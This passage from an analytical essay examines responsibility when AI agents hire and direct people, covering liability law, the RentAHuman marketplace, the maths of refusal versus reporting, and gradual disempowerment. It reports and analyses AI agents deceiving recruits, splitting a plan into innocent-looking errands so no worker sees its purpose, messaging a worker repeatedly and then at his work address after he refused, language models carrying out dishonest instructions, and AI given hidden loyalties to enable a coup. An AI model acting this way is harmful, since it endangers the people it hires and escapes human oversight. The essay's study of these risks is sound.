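Part of Krook's argument holds. An AI agent that recruits people, lies to them and adjusts its plan when they get suspicious is doing things a faulty machine doesn't do. If an agent did this to get someone killed, a fine for poor supervision would seem a feeble response, but a prosecutor might have no other penalty to seek. The problem of the unknown operator also remains, although it isn't new. The police have always had trouble finding people who hire others anonymously, and AI makes it easier for one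 person to hire a thousand people this way.

Krook's proposed remedies vary in quality. One borrows from the Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of a dangerous animal is liable for the damage it does, whether or not he was careless. Treating the user as the "keeper" of a dangerous agent would make the person who chose to release it liable. Krook rejects punishing the AI, partly because a user could open a new chat window and start again.

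Krook also proposes strict liability (liability without fault) for users and for the people agents hire, where the risks are common knowledge. This seems unfair to the people hired. Someone who earns $20 for carrying a parcel can't investigate who sent it, and the threat of prosecution won't help her do so. English law already covers people who suspect a crime and deliberately avoid asking, because courts can treat wilful ignorance as knowledge.

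### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article of that name. He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. A machine that learns keeps changing its behavior, so at some point neither its manufacturer nor its operator has enough control to deserve the blame. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

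Critics deny that responsibility requires so much control. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich considered a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon. The commander can't predict whom it will shoot, but he controls whether it goes out, and Himmelreich thinks this can make the commander responsible for the deaths. By the same reasoning, a restaurant owner who controls whether an AI gives Jane orders could be responsible for what she does when she follows them. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argued that we can hold people responsible in several ways. For example, we can demand an explanation or a change from the people behind a system without proving that they controlled the outcome.

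These replies work well for careless owners but less well for careful ones. If the restaurant tested its AI manager thoroughly, read its logs every evening and had no warning of the trolley order, it is hard to say what the owner should feel guilty about. He should still pay for the accident, since he profits from the system, but that doesn't mean he is to blame for it, and Matthias was writing about blame.

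The responsibility gap may also be smaller with people than with robots, because a person like Jane can see the trolley, understand the risk and refuse. If she goes ahead anyway, she bears some responsibility. The gap is complete only if she was deceived or had no way to know of the risk, as with the drums that looked empty.

Large organisations spread blame long before they had AI. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. One official drafts a policy, another approves it and dozens carry it out, and when it does harm, each can truthfully say that he played a small part. Thompson thought that we could still often hold individual officials responsible by asking what each of them knew and could have done. On this view, finding out who did what in a company with an AI manager takes work, as it does in other organisations.

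That is mostly right, and an AI's logs may make the investigation easier. But Thompson assumes that a person made each decision. A human supervisor who ordered someone to move the trolley alone can explain himself, admit that he was wrong and lose his job. If an AI gave the order, investigators have to turn to whoever set it up, who may have done nothing worse than ask it to save time. An owner who would be ashamed to give such an order himself may find it convenient to have an AI give it.

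### The moral crumple zone

When blame doesn't reach the people in charge, it often falls on the person nearest the accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish called this person the moral crumple zone in a 2019 article, *Moral Crumple Zones*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator who had little control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

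One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve was shut. They believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Early accounts blamed them, although a presidential commission also criticised the plant's design and their training.

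Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots stalled the plane. They made mistakes, but they had little practice in flying by hand at that altitude because the autopilot normally did it, and they had to take over just after the speed sensors failed.

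The pattern appeared again in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she wasn't blameless. The objection is to blaming her alone, when Uber had designed a job in which a person had to watch a car drive itself for hours and react within seconds.

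Elish's operators were at least supposed to be in charge of their machines, but people who take orders from an AI aren't, so blaming them alone would be worse than blaming the operators alone. It would also be easy to blame only Jane, because a passer-by saw her lose hold of the trolley and nobody saw the order. Vicarious liability is one of the best protections against this, since it moves the cost to the company without denying Jane's part. People hired by AI clients usually don't have that protection.

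### Blaming the AI employee

Inside companies, blame can also move from people to the AI. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, surveyed 1,261 managers in personnel and finance departments and found that 23% worked for organisations that already listed AI agents on their organisation or workflow charts. One manager quoted in Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* described how colleagues talked about an AI agent's errors: "Kevin made a mistake. Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

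The researchers then ran an experiment and analyzed results from 813 managers. Each had 20 minutes to check up to five documents that contained deliberate errors. Some read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool. Others read that an employee who reported to them had written the documents, either an AI named ALEX-3 or a human named Alex. Personnel managers checked job descriptions and finance managers checked budget documents, but within each field the documents were the same regardless of the stated author.

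The score combined two things: precision, the share of flagged passages that really were errors, and recall, the share of errors that the manager found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A manager who flagged eight passages and caught four of the ten real errors would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 0.4 and a score of 0.44.

Across the whole sample, the labels made no statistically significant difference to any of the main results. But among managers whose organisations already had AI on the organisation chart, the "AI employee" label reduced the average accuracy score from 0.44 to about 0.37, a fall of 16%. It also made them about 22 percentage points more likely to ask for another review, from a baseline of 50%, even though an unnecessary request cost them money. The human label produced no comparable fall in accuracy.

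These managers also took less responsibility. When the documents came from an AI tool, managers assigned 51% of the responsibility to themselves and 19% to the AI system. When the documents came from the AI employee, ALEX-3, the managers' share was about 9 points lower and the AI's about 8 points higher. Nobody can fire or sue ALEX-3, so no one took on the responsibility that managers shifted to it.

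The result is preliminary and comes from a small group. If 23% of the 813 managers had AI on their charts, about 60 of those managers received each label. Organisations with AI on their charts also differed from the others in size and industry, although Wiles and colleagues found that neither explained the pattern.

Participants in the experiment supervised an AI but took no orders from one, so it can't show whether Jane would check an AI manager's orders less carefully than a human's, or feel less responsible for the trolley. It is more relevant to the owner who reads the AI manager's logs in the evening. The passer-by's claim may depend on whether the owner supervised the AI properly, and calling the AI a manager might make the owner less careful.

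## Whether dependence on human workers keeps an AI under control

When a company's owners stop checking what its AI manager does, the workers may be the only people who notice that something is wrong. One reassuring argument is that an AI on a server can't carry a parcel or turn a valve, so it needs people, who can refuse, call the police, strike or quit.

The French writer Étienne de La Boétie made a similar argument about tyrants in the sixteenth century. In his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, he asked where a tyrant gets so many eyes and hands if his subjects don't lend them to him, and he thought the tyrant would fall once they stopped. On the instrument view, people are also eyes and hands, but this means that they contribute nothing of their own, whereas La Boétie thought it gave them power.

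The argument requires workers to be agents, and the evidence so far suggests that they are. But critics doubt its other assumptions: that workers know enough about a plan to object to it, that they would give up their pay to do so, and that nobody else would take their place.

### Refusing and reporting

A refusal stops a plan only if everyone who could do the job refuses, whereas a single report may be enough. Suppose n people are available, each would refuse with probability r, and each would report the job with probability q. If they decide independently:

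chance that everyone refuses = rⁿ

chance that at least one person reports = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

One listing on RentAHuman asked people to open email accounts in bulk and attracted 87 applicants. Suppose, using invented rates, that each applicant independently had a 90% chance of refusing once they understood the job, and only a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that all 87 would refuse is 0.9⁸⁷, or about 1 in 10,000, while the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.95⁸⁷, or about 99%.

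A large supply of workers therefore makes refusal almost useless and reporting much more effective. A strike is an exception because strikers don't decide independently, but 87 applicants who have never met would struggle to organise one.

Reporting works only if someone notices a problem and someone else acts on the report. The UK AI Security Institute said in August 2026 that the maintainer of a software project had rejected an AI agent's malicious code. A courier usually can't inspect a parcel as closely as a maintainer can inspect code. If a job consisted of errands so small that only one person in 1,000 would report them, the chance that at least one of 87 people would make a report would fall to about 8%.

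An agent could split a plan into such errands, as in Krook's imagined terrorist attack. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, gives a less dramatic example in which a user wants to know someone's daily routine. The agent pays one stranger to note when a person leaves a building each morning, another to photograph an address in the afternoon, and a third to check which car is parked outside a house at night.

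### Human organisations that keep secrets

Human organisations have hidden their purposes from workers in the same way. During the Second World War, young women at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, adjusted dials to keep the needles on gauges within range. Most learned only after the bombing of Hiroshima that they had been separating uranium. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who did know what the project was for, left in late 1944 when he heard that Germany had given up on its own bomb, but the others finished the work.

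An AI could keep such secrets more easily because fewer people need to know them. The managers of a secret project have to understand at least part of the plan, and any of them might reveal it. An AI can divide the work, hire the workers and combine the results by itself, so perhaps only its user knows the plan, or no human does.

An agent's speed makes this worse. The JURIST commentary points out that an agent can create hundreds of small tasks in the time a person takes to write an email. The police would have less time to uncover a plot before it was carried out.

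An AI is also more consistent than a group of conspirators, who may quarrel, panic or change their minds. But consistency can make an AI easier to detect. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026), a study of RentAHuman's listings, identified automated accounts partly by their nearly identical job titles and the short gaps between their posts. The busiest account posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart.

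The most important difference may be who can remove whoever is in charge. A board can dismiss a chief executive, and officers sometimes overthrow a dictator. The owner of an AI manager like Luna can easily remove it if he wants to. But if the owner is the problem, replacing human managers with an AI removes the people best placed to act against him. And if nobody knows who runs an AI client, there may be no one who can switch it off.

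### How an AI agent hires a person

RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, is the best available test of these arguments because it gives AI agents access to so many people. The slogan on RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*, its homepage, is "Give your AI a body." Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp* reproduces the company's instructions for connecting an agent to the site. Hiring someone for a job takes five steps:

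1. The agent registers with a name and an email address. It can link itself to a human operator but doesn't have to.
2. It searches profiles by skill and price. In one of the company's examples, it looks for someone who opens jars for no more than $50.
3. It contacts one person directly, or posts a job with up to 500 places and chooses from the applicants.
4. The client pays into escrow, which holds the money until the work is finished. Business accounts can pay afterwards.
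5. The worker sends proof, such as a photograph, and the client releases the money or disputes the result. In another example, the worker gets the money automatically two days after the deadline if the client does nothing.

Under the instructions, the agent's operator makes the payment for certain bookings, so a person may still see the bill. According to Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains*, the site charges the client an 18% fee on top of the price of the job. The site's terms make the client responsible for the agent's actions and for paying anyone the agent hires.

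### Many workers and few jobs

The company claimed 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. The French site Clubic found more than 800,000 profiles in September, although the homepage listed about 787,000 in December. Clubic points out that the number of profiles doesn't show how many people have earned anything.

Mehta and Deshkumar examined the 303 jobs that were public on 20 February and found only two with both a recorded worker and a completed status. Clients had marked another 35 as completed, but there was no record that anyone had got those jobs. A further 48 had recorded workers but were not marked as completed, though some may have been finished later.

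Some clients may have got the work without paying. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page, as a listing asked, and sent a screenshot as proof, but the client never accepted the application or paid. The researchers suspect this was common, but a single test can't show that, and some clients may simply have closed jobs they no longer wanted.

Reporters also found little paid work. Gizmodo found only one person who said he had completed a task and been paid, and he had done it on a computer. Futurism described an offer of $40 to collect a package from a San Francisco post office. Thirty people applied, but two days later the client had not chosen any of them and the package was still there.

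It is also unclear how many of the clients were AI agents. In February, 99 of the 303 jobs arrived through the site's channels for software, but people can use those channels too, and some AI agents may have posted through the ordinary website. The site labelled 300 of the 303 clients as human, including all 99 that had used the software channels, so workers couldn't tell whether a person or an AI agent had hired them.

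*La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (iProfesional, 2026) reports a later count of 779 jobs, with 676 labeled as coming from people and 72 from AI agents. If the labels are right, the agents' share was 9%, but nobody outside the company can check them. In October, workers were still reporting little or no pay.

One case shows what an AI agent did when a worker refused to cooperate. In *Man Lets AI Rent His Body*, Wilkins describes how the Wired reporter Reece Rogers offered to work for $20 an hour, then $5, and got no messages. He then accepted $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic. When the job turned out to be an advertising stunt for a start-up, he ignored the agent. It sent him ten follow-up messages, as often as every 30 minutes, and then wrote to his work email.

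The agent could do nothing more to Rogers, who had a salary and was writing an article. Someone who needed the $110 might have delivered the flowers anyway. In February there were about 45 registered workers for every opening, so a more competent agent could have replaced Rogers.

### Tasks that people should have refused

Mehta and Deshkumar sorted the jobs they considered abusive into six categories.

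| Kind of task | Jobs | Share of all 303 | Median pay per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking on places or people | 12 | 4.0% | $10 |
| Opening accounts for someone else to use | 8 | 2.6% | $13 |
| Faking interest on social media | 5 | 1.7% | $1 |
| Collecting sign-up bonuses dishonestly | 5 | 1.7% | $4 |
| Posing as someone else at work | 4 | 1.3% | $60 an hour |
| Helping to get past login codes | 1 | 0.3% | $60 |

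These add up to 35 jobs, or 12% of the total, although the paper counts 51 abusive jobs (17%) when it tests ways to screen them out. The categories are also broad. Seven of the 12 jobs in the first row came from a system that paid people to make phone calls, for example to ask a public institution about its opening hours. In another of the 12, an agent called Clawdia asked someone to bring a cold drink to a person at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. Both tasks may have been harmless, but the workers would have had no way to tell.

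Other tasks were more obviously wrong. A client offered $60 an hour for someone to impersonate another person in job interviews and daily meetings, and asked for discretion. A related job from the same client had 72 applicants, and 79 people applied to help with login codes. Some applicants might not have gone on to do the work, but these figures suggest that a client could replace anyone who refused.

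Marketplaces where people hire people have the same problem. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found abuse in about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, a larger share than on RentAHuman. The researchers may have counted abuse differently, but there is no sign that AI clients made the problem worse, at least in the first two weeks.

Screening by the marketplace might work better than relying on workers to refuse, because the marketplace can see all of an account's jobs. Seven simple rules, such as looking for phrases about creating accounts, flagged 51 abusive jobs and only one harmless one. But Mehta and Deshkumar tested the rules on jobs they had already classified, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones, and clients could reword their listings to avoid them. The researchers also want the site to stop clients from closing jobs without paying or formally rejecting applicants,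 and to show workers whether a job came from software, which, if accurate, would at least give suspicious workers something to report.

### What machines do instead

Machines may refuse fewer bad instructions than people do. In the experiments in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants played a die-rolling game and a tax-reporting game in which they could earn more by having a person or a language model report false numbers for them. Roughly 25% to 40% of the people who received fully dishonest instructions carried them out, even though refusing could cost them money. The language models did so roughly 60% to 95% of the time, depending on the task and model.

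Explicit prohibitions written for the task reduced the models' cheating but usually didn't eliminate it.

The human refusals would have been a weak safeguard if the person giving the instructions could keep asking new people. If 30% of people would comply, the chance that at least one of ten would is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. Refusal is a much better safeguard when the job requires a rare skill or a particular official's signature, because there may be only one or two people to ask.

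If a language model refuses a task, every copy of it will probably refuse too, so replacing it with another copy doesn't help. But anyone who can choose a different model, or retrain the same one, can avoid the refusals.

### Why states and firms serve people

Human refusal matters to whole societies as well as to individual plots. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, but also simply by taking part. A shop sells coffee because people can pay for it, and most of them can pay because someone needs their work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of GDP.

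Governments depend on people too. They need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given them reasons to build schools and extend the vote. Even a dictator has to avoid angering his police. If AI did most of the work, a government could fund itself with taxes from AI companies and enforce its orders with machines, so it would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

This could happen without any AI trying to take power. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose to a faster competitor that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Companies that gain from the change can also spend their profits lobbying against limits on it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people stay rich but lose their influence, and a worst case, in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food.

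Putting an AI in charge of workers would remove only part of this dependence. A warehouse managed by an AI still needs pickers, who earn wages and can quit, but it no longer needs people's judgement about how to run it. A government office could change in the same way before it replaced any staff. Kulveit and colleagues note that officials interpret rules as they apply them, which lets some human judgement into the system. A clerk would lose that discretion if an AI told her exactly what to say, even though she still had her job.

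The historical evidence for the argument is mixed. Plantation owners depended completely on enslaved people and treated them terribly. When the Black Death made workers scarce in the fourteenth century, many of them in western Europe gained higher wages and more freedom, but landlords in much of eastern Europe later tightened serfdom. Being needed helps people only if they can act together or, unlike the workers in *Manna*, leave for a better employer.

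Kulveit and colleagues compare an AI-funded government to states that live on oil money and can ignore their citizens. Norway also earns a great deal from oil, but it was a democracy long before it found any, and its government still answers to voters. Strong institutions might likewise keep a government serving its people after their work loses value. But Norway still needs its citizens as soldiers, officials and nurses, so it only shows what happens when a state needs their taxes less, not when it doesn't need them at all.

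Another objection, made in the critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. A long pause before machines could do most physical work would leave people some of their bargaining power and give governments time to protect the rest by law. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

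### Seizing power with AI

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider what a few people could do if they no longer needed others to cooperate. Someone who wants to take over a country today needs soldiers and officials to obey. In August 1991, members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup in Moscow soon collapsed.

The authors describe three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle:

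- A leader could replace soldiers or officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally.
- Someone at an AI company could give its systems a hidden loyalty before the army or government starts using them.
- A small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it for hacking, planning or designing weapons.

Soldiers are not a reliable safeguard either. In 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The authorities court-martialled him, and his army went in under other officers. He was replaceable, like the applicants on RentAHuman, even though he commanded thousands of men and knew what the order meant.

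An AI trained to refuse illegal orders might be more dependable than a soldier, since nobody can be sure beforehand what a frightened 19-year-old will do. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose rules against helping with a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and shared access to the strongest systems. But these measures work only if auditors can detect a loyalty that the AI's makers want to hide, and if the leader the measures are meant to restrain can't dismiss the auditors.

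### Companies founded and run by AIs

People who disagree about whether humans will stay in control often talk past each other. To find out where they disagree, the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes, in *Will almost all future companies eventually be founded and run by autonomous AIs?*, suggests asking them the question in his title. He gives five reasons that people offer for answering no:

- Language models will never be as good as the best people at running companies. Byrnes replies that he asked about AIs, and future ones may not be language models.
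- No AI will ever be that good. He replies that human brains show what is physically possible, and that an AI could gather a thousand lifetimes of experience.
- People will always be just as good as AIs. He thinks this underestimates how much skill it takes to build a company like Amazon.
- Governments will forbid it. He expects companies to get around such laws by having a person sign the paperwork while AIs make the decisions.
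- Founders will prefer to stay in charge and ask an AI for advice. He would like this to be true, but thinks it would take only one person who decided to start 100,000 companies at once.

His reply about the law is the most relevant to the workers. The person who signs the paperwork could refuse, so the AI would still depend on somebody. But she would know only what the AI told her, and it could find someone else to sign. A law could give her more power by making her personally liable and requiring the company to let her see its records. Such a law would also make her harder to replace.

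The reply about the 100,000 companies is less convincing. These companies could outnumber all others and still employ few people and sell very little. Each would need customers, suppliers and usually a bank account. Mona, for example, couldn't sign in to Sweden's identity system. Better AI would solve some of these problems, but a bank can still refuse to deal with a company that has no person in charge.

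Needing people to do physical work wouldn't stop such a company, since Luna and Mona have already hired staff. *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history that its author says is not a prediction, describes many companies with a human board, human workers and almost no human managers. In that history, the law in most countries still requires human directors, but the directors increasingly leave their work to AI. The companies keep people for physical tasks until cheap general-purpose robots arrive in the late 2030s.

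### When robots can do the work

A worker's refusal can't hurt an employer much more than replacing her would. Today the employer has to find another person, which is easy on a site with hundreds of thousands of profiles but much harder if the job requires a qualified electrician. Once a robot could do the job, the employer could replace even the electrician for the price of the machine. A strike would also lose most of its force, because the employer could replace everyone at once.

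Replacing workers with robots would also remove witnesses. The Oak Ridge employees didn't know what they were making, but they knew where they worked, and some might have guessed. A warehouse run entirely by robots could keep detailed logs, but only those with access to the logs would know what had happened there.

People would keep some power as long as robots depended on them for repairs, electricity and computer chips. After the first stage that Davidson and Hadshar describe, robots would probably take over the physical work unevenly. For a time, relatively few technicians might be able to stop a great many machines. These technicians would know much more about what they were helping with than someone who carries a parcel to a bench. But a government or company could watch or bribe a few thousand technicians more easily than a few hundred million workers.

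Some of the people whom AI clients hire today may be helping to end this dependence by supplying the data on human movement that Douglas thought robots lacked. Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, a profile written by the company, lists recording household chores to train robots as one of the company's past jobs. The company's instructions for AI agents reserve a type of long-running data collection for a partner called Figure, apparently the maker of humanoid robots. In February, an account that seemed to belong to an AI agent wrote "I need a body" in a listing that offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, and 31 people applied.

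If robots did replace these workers, any refusals would have to come from the robots' software. A manufacturer could train them to refuse illegal orders, and a legislature could require it to do so. Inspectors would have to retest the robots after every update, because one update could make all of them stop refusing at once.
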